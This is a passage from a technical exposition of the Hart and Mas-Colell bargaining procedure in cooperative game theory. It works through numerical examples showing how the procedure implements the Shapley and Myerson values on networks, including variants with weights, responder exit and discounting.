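| 0.99 | 38.22, 10.89, 10.89 | 37.89, 10.95, 11.16 | 37.89, 11.16, 10.95 | 38, 11, 11 |

Player 1 benefits from being the proposer, but players 2 and 3 do not. At ρ = 0.9, player 2 gets 10.5 as proposer and an average of 11.25 as responder. The formula for the proposer's payoff implies that proposing is an advantage if the player's marginal contribution to the other active players is greater than the player's value. Player 1's marginal contribution is 60 and value is 38, whereas player 2's are 6 and 11.

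The majority game is a more extreme case, since each player has a marginal contribution of 0 to the other two but a value of 1/3. At ρ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.3 and each responder gets 0.35. At ρ = 0, the proposer gets nothing.

Calvo and Gutiérrez-López write that the bargaining power is "on the side of the proposer". This is true in the sense that the proposer never has to give the responders more than they would get by refusing. But the proposer gains little from this position if the others would do nearly as well, or better, without them. In convex games, the proposer never gets less than their Shapley value, because that value is an average of the player's marginal contributions, and a player's marginal contribution is largest when they join all the others.

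Balanced contributions explain why these advantages and disadvantages cancel out. When player i proposes, player j receives less than a_j(S) by

(1 − ρ) [ a_j(S) − a_j(S\i) ].

The term in brackets is player i's contribution to player j. When i proposes, i takes a fraction 1 − ρ of this contribution from j if it is positive, and compensates j if it is negative. When j proposes, j takes the same fraction of j's contribution to i. The two contributions are equal under the Shapley value, and i and j are equally likely to propose, so on average neither gains from the other.

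In Serrano's game, players 1 and 2 each contribute 11 to the other. At ρ = 0.9, each can take 1.1 from the other by proposing. Players 2 and 3 contribute −16 to each other, since either would get 27 instead of 11 if the other left. As proposer, player 2 therefore takes 1.1 from player 1, pays 1.6 to player 3, and ends up 0.5 below the average of 11.

### What the continuation probability changes

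The expected payoffs equal the Shapley value for every ρ below 1, but the individual offers do not. When ρ = 0, player 1 in Serrano's game gets 60 a third of the time and 27 otherwise, which averages to the player's Shapley value of 38. The Shapley value is therefore a poor predictor of the terms of a particular deal, even if the players follow the equilibrium exactly.

The offers approach the value as ρ tends to 1. The difference between each payoff in an offer and the player's value is proportional to the breakdown probability, 1 − ρ, so reducing that probability from 0.1 to 0.01 makes every difference ten times smaller. In a passage that Vidal-Puga quotes, Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that for ρ close to 1 "there is little dispersion among individual proposals" and that the first-mover effect vanishes.

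A breakdown probability of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 1,000, leads to the same average as the certain loss of the proposer. Suppose the players in Serrano's game expected an equal split of 20 each, and let ρ = 0.99. As proposer, player 1 could offer the others 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 0 = 19.8 each and keep 20.4. If player 2 or 3 proposed, player 1 could insist on 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 27 = 20.07. Player 1's average would then be 20.18, not the 20 that the players expected.

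The correction is small because the risk is small, but it always points towards the Shapley value. If the players expect payoffs e_i that add up to v(S), the best offers give player i an average of

ρ e_i + (1 − ρ) φ_i(S).

For ρ below 1, this equals e_i only if e_i is the Shapley value. Now suppose there is a deadline, and the three players must share 60 equally if they are still together after k failed rounds. Any pair left by an earlier exit bargains under the usual rules. Backward induction gives player 1 an expected payoff of 38 − 18ρ^k at the start. With ρ = 0.99, this is about 31.4 for 100 rounds and about 37.9 for 500. The smaller the risk of an exit in each round, the more rounds it takes for the effect of the final equal split to become small.

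The argument fails at ρ = 1 because the correction is then zero, so any expectation about how to share v(N) is self-fulfilling. Algebraically, the two sides of the equation for a_i(S) are identical, and we cannot divide by 1 − ρ because it is zero. Suppose everyone in Serrano's game proposes 20 each and refuses anything less. A refusal only leads to another round with the same offer, so nobody can gain by deviating, and these strategies form a stationary equilibrium. The same is true of giving 60 to player 1 and nothing to the others, or of any other division without negative payoffs. The worths of the smaller groups no longer matter, since no smaller group can become active. The procedure therefore gives a definite prediction when the breakdown probability is very close to zero, but not when it is exactly zero.

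### The possible loss of the proposer

Serrano sums up the proposer's position as "If my offer is rejected today, I may not be around tomorrow". A responder considering a refusal must therefore consider what the group would be worth without the proposer. This is how marginal contributions enter the bargaining, although in equilibrium nobody needs to leave.

The threats behind balanced contributions were hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the player who made them. In this procedure, the proposer would also lose by leaving, with a payoff of 0, but once someone has refused, chance decides whether the proposer leaves, and the proposer cannot cancel that risk. The threat is credible only because the exit is built into the rules. This rule fits a negotiation in which a rejected proposer may take offence or find other business, but it is less natural if a proposer who wants to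 stay can make another offer.

Serrano points out two other features of the rules. Players who leave take their resources with them, so the others can earn only v(S\i), and the terms of a refused offer have no effect on what follows. By contrast, in a procedure that Serrano designed for bankruptcy problems, if a player refuses an offer, its terms determine how much that player and the proposer then have to divide. Applied to his three-player game with player 1 as the proposer, that procedure gives 54 to player 1 and 3 to each of the others.

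The result also depends on who may have to leave after a refusal. The proposer can claim a marginal contribution because the proposer bears that risk. As Calvo and Gutiérrez-López report, Hart and Mas-Colell found that if a randomly chosen responder may leave instead, the players expect equal shares of v(N).

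## Running the procedure on a network

The rules of the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure do not involve links, so we account for the network by having an active set S divide v^g(S), the total worth of the components of g|S, instead of v(S). Hart and Mas-Colell's 1996 theorem covers every monotone game. When v^g is monotone, each player's expected payoff in a stationary subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore the Shapley value of v^g, which is the Myerson value by definition.

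The theorem also determines what the remaining players expect after someone leaves, but this needs a small check. The players in S must face the same game that their own network g|S would produce. They do, because the components of any group within S depend only on the links among that group's members. Let μ_i(S) be player i's Myerson value in the network g|S. If player i proposes, each responder j gets

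ρ μ_j(S) + (1 − ρ) μ_j(S\i),

and player i keeps the rest of v^g(S). All of this is a direct corollary of the 1996 theorem, as is the convergence of the offers to the Myerson value when ρ approaches 1. The theorem does not tell us which games and networks make v^g monotone, or what happens if the components bargain separately. Those two questions need short proofs of their own.

No published paper seems to state the network result as a separate theorem, perhaps because the corollary seemed too short to publish. *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* mentions Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure only as a route to the Shapley value. For the Myerson value, it constructs a different procedure, in which linked players negotiate in pairs and a refusal deletes their link. Navarro and Perea also use bilateral negotiations in *A Simple Bargaining Procedure for the Myerson Value*. Slikker (2007),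 in *Bidding for surplus in network allocation problems*, designed mechanisms for the Myerson value and two other network rules. The corollary covers cases that the 2001 theorem on pairwise negotiation leaves out, since that theorem requires a strictly convex game and a network without cycles. But the 2001 theorem does not assume stationary strategies.

### The path at ρ = 0.9

In the majority game with links 1–2 and 2–3, the Myerson value is (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If one end player leaves, the other end player and player 2 expect 1/2 each. If player 2 leaves, the two end players have nothing to share.

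Suppose ρ = 0.9 and player 1 proposes. By refusing, player 2 would get 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65 on average, and player 3 would get 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.20. Player 1 has to offer them these amounts and keeps 0.15. When player 2 proposes, each end player would get only 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.15 on average by refusing, so player 2 keeps 0.70. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

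| ρ | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Player 3 proposes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| 0.9 | 0.15, 0.65, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.65, 0.15 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| 0.99 | 0.165, 0.665, 0.170 | 0.165, 0.670, 0.165 | 0.170, 0.665, 0.165 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

At ρ = 0.9, player 1 gets 0.15 as proposer but 0.20 when player 3 proposes, because the two end players compete for the same partner. If player 1 left, player 3's expected payoff would rise from 1/6 to 1/2, so player 3 could gain by refusing player 1's offer and accepts only a payoff above 1/6. Player 2 would lose if player 1 left and therefore accepts slightly less than 2/3. Player 1 gains only 1/60 from player 2's lower payoff but gives player 3 an extra 1/30, which leaves player 1 with 1/60 less than its expected payoff of 1/6. When player 3 proposes, player 1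 receives the extra 1/30.

Player 1's 0.15 also equals the payoff player 1 would expect after a refusal, 0.9 × 1/6, because players 2 and 3 can earn the whole unit by themselves. There are therefore equilibria in which the end players' offers fail and one of them may have to leave. Expected payoffs are the same in these equilibria, so on this network the prediction of average payoffs is firmer than the prediction of immediate agreement.

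A player at the end of a path can still benefit from proposing. In Serrano's game without link 1–3, the Myerson value is (29, 29, 2). At ρ = 0.9, player 3 keeps 2.4 as proposer and gets 1.8 when anyone else proposes. Players 1 and 2 would each fall from 29 to 27 if player 3 left, so player 3 does not have to compensate them for giving up the chance that this happens.

Middlemen can compete in the same way. Suppose players 1 and 3 can earn 1 together, but the only links are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, so they need either player 2 or player 4 to connect them. No group without both 1 and 3 earns anything. A sole middleman would have a Myerson value of 1/3. With two middlemen, each has 1/12, and players 1 and 3 have 5/12 each. At ρ = 0.9, player 2 keeps 0.075 when it proposes and gets about 0.108 when player 4 proposes.

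This last example is a little surprising because the original game v is convex, and in convex games a proposer never gets less than their Shapley value. But the network game v^g is not convex. Player 2 adds 1 to the pair {1,3} but nothing to {1,3,4}, because player 4 already connects players 1 and 3. Anne van den Nouweland and Peter Borm showed in 1991 that a convex v gives a convex v^g if the members of every cycle are all linked to one another. A network without cycles meets this condition, so when v is convex, no player on such a network is worse off for being the proposer.

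The core gives player 2 the whole unit on the path. In the procedure at ρ = 0, player 2 gets everything as proposer, but only half when an end player proposes. The core assumes that players 1 and 2 could share their unit without player 3, but the procedure does not let them do so while player 3 is active, because every agreement then needs player 3's consent. They can share the unit alone only if player 3 makes an offer that fails and then has to leave. If player 2 could sign a separate contract with one end player, we should therefore expect the other end player to get less than the Myerson value.

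### A player leaves with every link

A player who leaves the procedure takes all their links along. This is the threat in balanced contributions, and in equilibrium it determines the division. Since a proposer takes a fraction 1 − ρ of their contribution to each other player, the average offers match the players' expectations only if each player's gains as proposer equal their losses as responder:

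Σ_{j≠i} [ μ_j(S) − μ_j(S\i) ] = Σ_{j≠i} [ μ_i(S) − μ_i(S\j) ].

The left side is what i contributes to all the others, and the right side is what they contribute to i. On the path, player 1 contributes 1/6 to player 2 and −1/3 to player 3, for a total of −1/6. Players 2 and 3 contribute the same amounts to player 1.

The bargaining directly requires only that these totals be equal, not that contributions be equal for each pair. But the equations for all active sets, together with the full division of v^g(S), are equivalent to the recursion for the Shapley value, so they have only one solution. That solution is the Myerson value, which also balances contributions for each pair, so the equilibrium payoffs do too. Players 1 and 3 have no link, but they appear in each other's sums because each must accept the other's offers.

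Fairness, by contrast, refers to the network g − ij, which never arises during the bargaining. For example, if three players start with all three links, an exit leaves two players and one link, so the bargaining never reaches a path connecting all three. No player can threaten to cut a single link, and no offer depends on what would happen if someone did.

The equilibrium payoffs are nevertheless fair in Myerson's sense if one compares separate negotiations with and without a link. In Serrano's game at ρ = 0.9, when player 1 proposes, player 1 gets 40.2 on the complete network and 32.1 without link 1–3. Player 3 gets 9.9 and 1.8 respectively, so both lose 8.1. When player 2 proposes, both lose 10.8, and each loses 9 on average over the three proposers.

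Individual offers do not always have this property. If two players share 1 through a single link and neither can earn anything alone, then at ρ = 0.9 the proposer loses 0.55 and the responder loses 0.45 when the link is cut, so their losses are equal only on average. Fairness is thus a consequence of the equilibrium, whereas balanced contributions reflect the threats players face. Anyone who finds losing one link a more realistic threat than losing a whole player needs a different procedure to justify the Myerson value, such as one in which players negotiate over each link separately.

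### Which games make v^g monotone

If v is superadditive and no player's worth alone is negative, v^g is monotone on every network. To prove this, add a player i to a group S that does not contain i. Let C₁, …, C_k be the components of g|S that include at least one of i's neighbours. These components and player i merge into a single component D, and every other component stays as it was. The change in the group's worth is therefore

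v^g(S∪i) − v^g(S) = v(D) − [ v(C₁) + … + v(C_k) ] ≥ v({i}) ≥ 0.

The first inequality holds because v is superadditive and D consists of i and the k separate groups. If player i has no neighbours in S, then D is {i} and the change is v({i}). Guillermo Owen showed in 1986 that v^g is superadditive whenever v is. The inequality above also covers the version of the procedure in which a player who leaves earns v({i}) instead of 0.

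The game v^g may not be monotone even if v is. Suppose that every non-empty group is worth 1, so v is monotone. On the path, v^g({1,3}) = 2, because players 1 and 3 are separate components and earn 1 each, while v^g(N) = 1. Player 2 connects them and so reduces the total by 1. The Myerson value is (1/2, 0, 1/2).

The procedure does not give these payoffs. Suppose the players expected them and player 2 were the proposer, with ρ = 0.9. Players 1 and 3 would each get 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 by refusing. An offer that both accept would have to give them 1.10 in total, which is 0.10 more than the group has. Player 2 has an expected payoff of 0 after a refusal, and would therefore rather make an offer that the others are sure to reject.

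The end players then have a reason to wait as well. If player 2 leaves, they earn 2 in total, so the possibility of this exit raises the three players' total expected payoff above 1. No agreement can give the players more than 1 in total, and each end player now also does better with a failed offer than with an acceptable one. In equilibrium, offers keep failing until somebody leaves, and each player is equally likely to leave first. If an end player leaves first, the remaining two share 1 equally. If player 2 leaves first, players 1 and 3 get 1 each. The expected payoffs are therefore (1/2, 1/3, 1/2) for any ρ between 0 and 1. The end players get their Myerson values, but player 2 gets 1/3 instead of 0, because player 2 gets 1/2 when an end player leaves first and never gets less than zero.

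This example assumes that connected players cannot work separately. If they could, each of the three would earn 1, the group would be worth 3, and the problem would disappear. Superadditivity is a reasonable assumption when a group can split up its work, but it is more doubtful when a link forces the two players it connects to work together.

Superadditivity is somewhat stronger than the proof needs. On a complete network, v^g is the same as v, so it is enough that v is monotone. For v^g to be monotone on every network, two conditions are necessary and sufficient. No single player can have a negative worth, and v(D) ≥ v(C₁) + … + v(C_k) must hold for every player i and every list of separate groups without i, where D again consists of i and all the groups. If the inequality failed for some player i and some groups, we could link all the members within each group and link player i to one member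 of each. Player i would then have a negative marginal contribution. A game in which two people earn 1 each alone and only 1 as a pair meets both conditions but is not superadditive.

### When the active players are not all connected

A player's exit can disconnect the network. If player 2 leaves the path, players 1 and 3 remain active but cannot cooperate. Under the rules as stated, they still make offers to each other about how to divide v({1}) + v({3}).

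In the majority game this amount is zero, but suppose player 1 could earn 0.2 alone and player 3 could earn 0.1. When player 1 proposes, player 3 expects 0.1 whether player 1 stays or leaves, so player 1 must offer exactly 0.1 and keeps 0.2. The split is the same when player 3 proposes, so neither player pays the other.

This generalises to components of any size. A player's Myerson value depends only on the player's own component. If the proposer i and a responder j are in different components, player i's exit would not affect j, so μ_j(S\i) = μ_j(S). The offer to j is then

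ρ μ_j(S) + (1 − ρ) μ_j(S) = μ_j(S),

which is j's exact value at every ρ. Together, the members of each other component receive that component's worth. The proposer is left with the worth of their own component and offers its members the same amounts as if the component were bargaining alone.

Component efficiency therefore follows from equilibrium play. The rules let players agree on a transfer from one component to another, but in equilibrium they do not.

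It would still be strange for people to need the consent of others they have no connection to. A more natural version of the procedure lets each component bargain by itself, with its own proposer and its own worth to divide. If someone leaves and the component breaks up, the pieces bargain separately. *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* uses the same rule when a deleted link disconnects the network.

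An induction on the number of players extends the 1996 theorem to this version, which the theorem does not directly cover because several bargains now run side by side. Suppose the result holds for all components smaller than C, and let player i propose in C. If the offer fails and i leaves, each remaining player j expects μ_j(C\i), even if i's departure splits the others into several pieces. Player j would expect the same payoff if all the pieces bargained together, so the lowest acceptable offers are the same as before. These continuation payoffs add up to v^g(C\i), so the proposer's share is also the same. Since v^g is monotone, the proposer never gains from a refusal. Each player's expected payoff is again the Myerson value.

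The two versions differ in how much the payoffs vary. For example, we can add players 4 and 5 to the path from the majority game. They are linked to each other but not to the first three players, and they can earn 1 as a pair and nothing alone. At ρ = 0.9, the possible payoffs for player 1 are as follows.

| Payoff of player 1 | Chance in one joint bargain | Chance with separate bargains |
|---|---|---|
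| 0.15 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 1/6 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

Player 1 receives 1/6 on average in both cases. In the joint bargain, player 4 or 5 proposes two times out of five, and player 1 then receives exactly 1/6.

The two versions agree only because delay in itself does not reduce payoffs. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López study the procedure with discounting. Suppose that two players have no link, player 1 can earn 1 alone and player 2 can earn nothing. Let ρ = 0.9 and let the discount factor be 0.95 per round. By their formula, player 2 expects about 0.17 in a joint bargain, because player 1 will give up part of the 1 to avoid the delay that player 2's refusal would cause. This violates component efficiency, since player 2 is alone in a component worth 0. With separate bargaining, player 1 would keep the whole 1. When time matters, therefore, only the separate version rules out transfers between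 unconnected players.

### Offers between players without a link

Even within one component, the rules may require players to bargain with players they are not linked to. On the path, player 1 must make player 3 an offer, which needs player 3's acceptance. One could object that if the two can negotiate, they can also cooperate, so the network should include link 1–3.

The usual reply is that players without a direct link can still communicate along a path. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes the players in Myerson's model as able to communicate either directly or through intermediaries. Player 1 can send an offer to player 3 through player 2, and the answer can come back the same way. The graph-restricted game already assumes something similar when it gives the connected group {1,2,3} its full worth, since players 1 and 3 need to coordinate to earn it. If player 2 leaves,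 players 1 and 3 lose contact, but with separate bargaining they no longer need it.

This reply assumes that player 2 passes the messages on. Player 2 would gain nothing by blocking them if the rules count an undelivered offer as a refused one, because player 2 could already refuse the offer openly. When player 1 proposes at ρ = 0.9, player 2 gets 0.65 by accepting and expects 0.65 after a refusal.

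Changing a message is more tempting. In Serrano's game without link 1–3, player 3 keeps 2.4 as proposer at ρ = 0.9, but would expect only 1.8 after a refusal. If player 2 could replace player 3's offer with a new one while player 3 remained at risk of having to leave, player 2 could claim nearly all of the 0.6 difference. The result therefore requires messages to arrive unaltered. This seems a mild assumption for a written contract that everyone signs, but a stronger one when a mediator carries offers between two parties that refuse to meet.

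Someone who rejects the reply altogether would have to restrict who may make offers to whom, which may change the payoffs. In *A strategic implementation of the average tree solution*, van den Brink, van der Laan and Moes (2013) let players on a network without cycles make proposals only to those they are connected to. The equilibrium payoffs follow a different rule, the average tree solution.

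## Changing who proposes and what a rejection costs

The payoffs in the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure also depend on two assumptions unrelated to who may make offers to whom. All active players are equally likely to propose, and the only risk from a rejection is that the proposer drops out. We can change these assumptions one at a time in the majority game with links 1–2 and 2–3, where the Myerson value is (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

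### Unequal chances of proposing

Suppose each player i has a positive weight w_i and becomes the proposer with probability w_i/w(S), where w(S) is the total weight of the active players. Responders still accept whatever they could expect after a refusal, so the formulas for the offers stay the same. The argument that a proposer never gains from a refusal does not involve the chances of proposing either. Only the average over proposers changes. The terms with ρ cancel as before, which leaves

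a_i(S) = (w_i/w(S)) [ v^g(S) − v^g(S\i) ] + Σ_{j≠i} (w_j/w(S)) a_i(S\j).

Skoda and Venel (2023) prove in *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* that this recursion gives the weighted Shapley value, which Shapley also proposed in 1953. They credit its network version, the weighted Myerson value, to Slikker and van den Nouweland (2000).

Let the weights on the path be 1, 2 and 1. Since ρ does not affect the averages, we can set it to 0. In a pair, the proposer then takes the whole unit, so an end player bargaining with player 2 alone expects 1/3. With all three active, player 1 gets 1/3 when player 3 proposes and nothing otherwise. Player 3 proposes a quarter of the time, so player 1 expects 1/12. Player 2 proposes half the time and takes everything, and otherwise gets 2/3, for an average of 5/6. The expected payoffs are (1/12, 5/6, 1/12).

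The gains from a link are now proportional to the weights. If players 1 and 2 cut their link, player 1 loses 1/12 and player 2 loses 1/6.

Proposing more often does not always benefit a player. If player 1 has a proposal weight of 2 and the others have 1 each, the payoffs are (1/6, 7/12, 1/4). Player 1 gets the same as with equal weights, while player 3 gains 1/12 at player 2's expense. If player 1's weight rises to 10, player 1's payoff falls to about 0.08 and player 3's rises to about 0.42. As proposer, player 1 has to compensate player 3 for the chance that player 1 will leave, and a larger weight means doing so more often.

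Another formula from Skoda and Venel shows the two effects of a weight more clearly. It breaks the game down into the surplus that each group creates beyond what its smaller groups create. On the path, the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} each create a surplus of 1. The full group's surplus is −1, because there is only one unit and the sum of the pairs' surpluses includes it twice. The weighted value divides each surplus among the group's members in proportion to their weights. With a weight of 2, player 1 gets 2/3 of the first pair's surplus but bears half of the full group's −1, so player 1's value is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

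Calvo and Gutiérrez (2012), in *Weighted Solidarity Values*, suggest that players may have unequal chances of proposing because some are more skilled or experienced negotiators. Others may represent larger groups, such as parties with more seats or countries with larger populations. For instance, if everyone in a firm is equally likely to make the first proposal, a team's chance of proposing is proportional to its size. The weights 1, 2 and 1 would therefore suit a path with a team of two in the middle, provided that the team can contribute only when both members take part.

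### When a responder may have to leave

Hart and Mas-Colell also considered a version in which a responder can be the one to leave. After a breakdown, the proposer leaves with probability α. Otherwise one of the responders leaves, each with the same chance. The original rule is the case α = 1. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2021), in *Recursive and bargaining values*, describe the equilibrium offers. If player i proposes, a responder j who refuses can expect

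ρ a_j(S) + (1 − ρ) [ α a_j(S\i) + ((1 − α)/(s − 1)) Σ_{k≠i,j} a_j(S\k) ].

There is no term for j's own departure because it pays nothing. Let m_k = v^g(S) − v^g(S\k) be player k's marginal contribution to the other active players. Averaging over proposers then gives

a_i(S) = (1/s) [ α m_i + ((1 − α)/(s − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} m_k + Σ_{k≠i} a_i(S\k) ].

Each player now receives only a fraction α of their marginal contributions, and the other players share the rest equally. The result still does not depend on ρ.

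The case α = 0 gives the equal division mentioned earlier. To prove this by induction, suppose that smaller groups divide their worth equally. For each other player k, the bracket then contains player i's equal shares of m_k and v^g(S\k), which add up to v^g(S)/(s − 1). There are s − 1 such players, so the bracket equals v^g(S) and player i gets v^g(S)/s.

For α between 0 and 1, the payoff is α times the Myerson value plus (1 − α) times an equal share of v^g(N). Such a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division is called an egalitarian Shapley value. On the path, α = 1/2 gives payoffs of (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

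To see why player 2 does worse, suppose that the players still expected the Myerson value, with ρ = 0.9 and α = 1/2. When player 1 proposes, player 2 would now accept 0.6375 instead of 0.65, because player 2 might have to leave after refusing. When player 2 proposes, a refusal is only half as likely as before to make player 2 leave, and each end player would benefit if the other left instead. The end players therefore ask for 0.1625 each instead of 0.15, and player 2 keeps 0.675 instead of 0.70. Player 2's average falls to 0.65, which is below the 2/3 that the players expected, so that expectation cannot be right.

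The probability α can also vary with the number of active players, s. If α is 1/s, every active player is equally likely to leave after a refusal, whoever made the offer. The resulting payoffs are the solidarity value, which on the path is (5/18, 4/9, 5/18). In Calvo and Gutiérrez's model, any number of players may leave after a refusal, but with equal weights the average payoffs also approach the solidarity value as the risk of leaving goes to zero.

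In that model, proposing is an advantage whenever a refusal would reduce the group's expected total payoff. The proposer can keep the full amount of that expected loss, which is the same whoever proposes. Doubling player 1's weight for proposing therefore raises player 1's limiting payoff from 5/18 to 7/18, whereas it has no effect under the original exit rule. Whether a player benefits from a greater chance to propose depends on who might leave after a refusal.

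### When delay is costly

Now return to the original exit rule with equal chances of proposing, but suppose that a payoff received one round later is worth only δ times as much. Responders then accept δ times what they accepted before for the same expectations. This leaves proposer i with

δρ a_i(S) + δ(1 − ρ) [ v^g(S) − v^g(S\i) ] + (1 − δ) v^g(S).

The first two terms are δ times the proposer's earlier payoff. The last is what a round's delay would cost the group if nobody left. Averaging over proposers and solving for a_i(S) gives

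a_i(S) = (θ/s) [ v^g(S) − v^g(S\i) + Σ_{j≠i} a_i(S\j) ] + (1 − θ) v^g(S)/s, with θ = δ(1 − ρ)/(1 − δρ).

Calvo and Gutiérrez-López showed in their earlier paper that this is the recursion for the discounted Shapley value with parameter θ. It gives the Myerson value at θ = 1 and equal division at θ = 0. On the path, each end player gets 1/3 − θ/6 and player 2 gets 1/3 + θ/3.

| δ | ρ | θ | Players 1 and 3, each | Player 2 |
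|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.908 | 0.182 | 0.636 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.655 | 0.224 | 0.552 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.160 | 0.307 | 0.387 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.330 | 0.340 |

With δ fixed below 1, the average payoffs depend on ρ and approach equal division as ρ approaches 1. The proposer still gets (1 − δ)v^g(S) more than the same player would get as a responder, so the individual offers do not approach the average. At δ = 0.95, the limiting offer on the path gives about 0.367 to the proposer and 0.317 to each responder.

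Discounting also reduces the effect of what players can earn alone. In the earlier two-player example where player 1 can earn 0.4 alone, player 1's payoff is 0.5 + 0.2θ, which falls from 0.7 without discounting to about 0.63 when θ = 0.655.

Hart and Mas-Colell wrote that time discounting "would not add anything essential to the analysis" and would require only minor changes to the conclusions. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López disagree, and I think it depends on how the risk of breakdown compares with discounting. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López consider rounds that become very short, so that ρ and δ approach 1 together. If proposers leave at a rate ω per unit of time and r is the discount rate, θ approaches ω/(ω + r). The Myerson value is then a good approximation if ω is much larger than r, however short the rounds are.

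Suppose a round takes a day and players discount at 5% a year. If the breakdown probability is 1 in 100 per round, θ is about 0.99 and the payoffs are about (0.169, 0.662, 0.169). If it is 1 in 10,000, θ is about 0.42 and the payoffs are about (0.26, 0.47, 0.26).

In the formula above, the proposer keeps the extra (1 − δ)v^g(S). This makes the payoffs more equal because the amount does not depend on the proposer's marginal contribution and everyone is equally likely to receive it. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López instead say the payoffs are more equal because delay gives responders more power, since a refusal postpones the agreement and so hurts the proposer. But delay hurts responders too, and the proposer is the one who keeps the extra amount.

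Unequal chances of proposing help separate the two explanations. If the weights are 1, 2 and 1 and δ stays below 1, the average payoffs approach (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) as ρ approaches 1, so the division is proportional to the chances of proposing rather than equal. The previous rule with α = 1/2 gives the same payoffs, so we could not tell from them whether responders risk having to leave or the players are impatient and player 2 proposes more often.

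Calvo and Gutiérrez-López's 2021 paper combines discounting with the rule under which a responder may leave. With α = 1/2, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, the payoffs on the path are about (0.279, 0.443, 0.279), which is closer to equal division than either produces alone.

All these results assume that an agreement must include every active player. In *Hart‐Mas-Colell implementation of the discounted Shapley value*, Kawamori (2016) lets the proposer choose a group as well as a division. The discounted Shapley value is still the outcome in equilibria where all active players agree at once, but such equilibria exist only under further conditions. There is no such equilibrium on the path, because player 2 does better by excluding an end player. At ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, player 2 keeps about 0.62 from an offer to both end players, but could keep 0.81 by offering player 1 the same 0.19 and excluding player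 3.

### When the whole negotiation may end

Calvo and Gutiérrez-López's second model has no discounting. After a breakdown, the proposer leaves with probability α, and otherwise the negotiation ends and everyone gets 0. A responder j who refuses player i's offer can therefore expect

ρ a_j(S) + (1 − ρ) α a_j(S\i).

The proposer keeps ρ a_i(S) + (1 − ρ)[v^g(S) − α v^g(S\i)]. Averaging gives the same recursion as discounting, with α in place of θ, and the average payoffs no longer depend on ρ. For α = 1/2, the offers on the path are as follows, with the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in order.

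| ρ | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.275, 0.475, 0.25 | 0.225, 0.55, 0.225 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 0.99 | 0.2525, 0.4975, 0.25 | 0.2475, 0.505, 0.2475 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

Player 3's offers are the mirror image of player 1's. All the offers approach the average because every loss from a refusal now has the factor 1 − ρ. With discounting, players lose from the one-round delay after a refusal even when a breakdown is almost impossible. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López designed the second model for this reason. They wanted to extend the result to games without transferable utility, where an average of efficient agreements may itself be inefficient.

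When an end player proposes, the risk that the negotiation ends weakens player 2's position. After a breakdown, player 2 can no longer count on a deal with the other end player, because with probability 1 − α nobody is left to deal with. Player 2 therefore accepts less, and the end players gain because they had less to lose if the negotiation ended.

The equilibrium offers are the same whether everyone loses in this event or only the person who refused, because a responder who considers refusing expects 0 in that event either way. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López show that the payoffs do not change if only the first responder to refuse leaves and the others continue. Under the rule with a random responder, by contrast, someone can refuse an offer and then see another responder leave.

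### Payments to players without links

Unequal weights do not cause transfers between components, because a player's weighted value in v^g still depends only on that player's own component. The two new exit rules, like discounting, do cause such transfers if unconnected players have to bargain together. Suppose link 2–3 is missing, so players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, while player 3 is isolated and can earn nothing. The Myerson value is then (1/2, 1/2, 0).

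If the players expected these payoffs under the original rule, players 1 and 2 would insist on 0.5 each when player 3 proposed. Suppose instead that ρ = 0.9 and a responder has to leave in half of all breakdowns. Players 1 and 2 would then accept 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475 each, which leaves 0.05 for player 3. They would accept the same amount if half of all breakdowns ended the negotiation, or if there were no such risk but δ were 0.95. In each case, they accept less than 0.5 because refusing player 3's offer could reduce their payoffs.

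Player 3 then also expects something when others propose. In equilibrium, player 3 gets 1/6 under either exit rule with α = 1/2 and about 0.115 with discounting. Calvo and Gutiérrez describe payments to players who contribute nothing as altruistic behaviour, but stress that the players are selfish and the payments come from the rules.

The mixture and the discounted value agree in all the examples so far. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López state that they always agree with three or fewer players, but with three players this is true only if each can earn the same amount alone. Suppose that three players have no links, player 1 can earn 1 alone, and the others can earn nothing. With a parameter of 1/2, the mixture gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and the discounted value gives (7/12, 5/24, 5/24). Player 1 therefore loses 1/3 under the mixture and 5/12 under the discounted value to players who did not help produce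 the unit.

Separate bargaining also prevents these transfers but still allows some equality within components. *The component-wise egalitarian Myerson value for Network Games* (2022) proposes a value that combines rewards for individual contributions with equal sharing and gives a mechanism that implements it in subgame perfect equilibrium.

When delay reduces payoffs, the choice between joint and separate bargaining can change expected payoffs even if everyone starts out connected. Suppose player 1 on the path could earn 0.2 alone, with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.95. If player 2 left and the end players still had to bargain together, player 3 would expect about 0.034 of player 1's earnings. Separate bargaining would remove that payment, raising player 1's expected payoff at the start by about 0.008 and lowering player 3's by the same amount.

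## When utility cannot be transferred

Utility is not transferable if, for example, the players share money but value each extra dollar less the more they have. A group S then has a set V(S) of feasible payoff vectors, with one payoff per member, instead of a sum to divide. The earlier games are the special case in which V(S) contains every vector whose entries add up to at most v(S).

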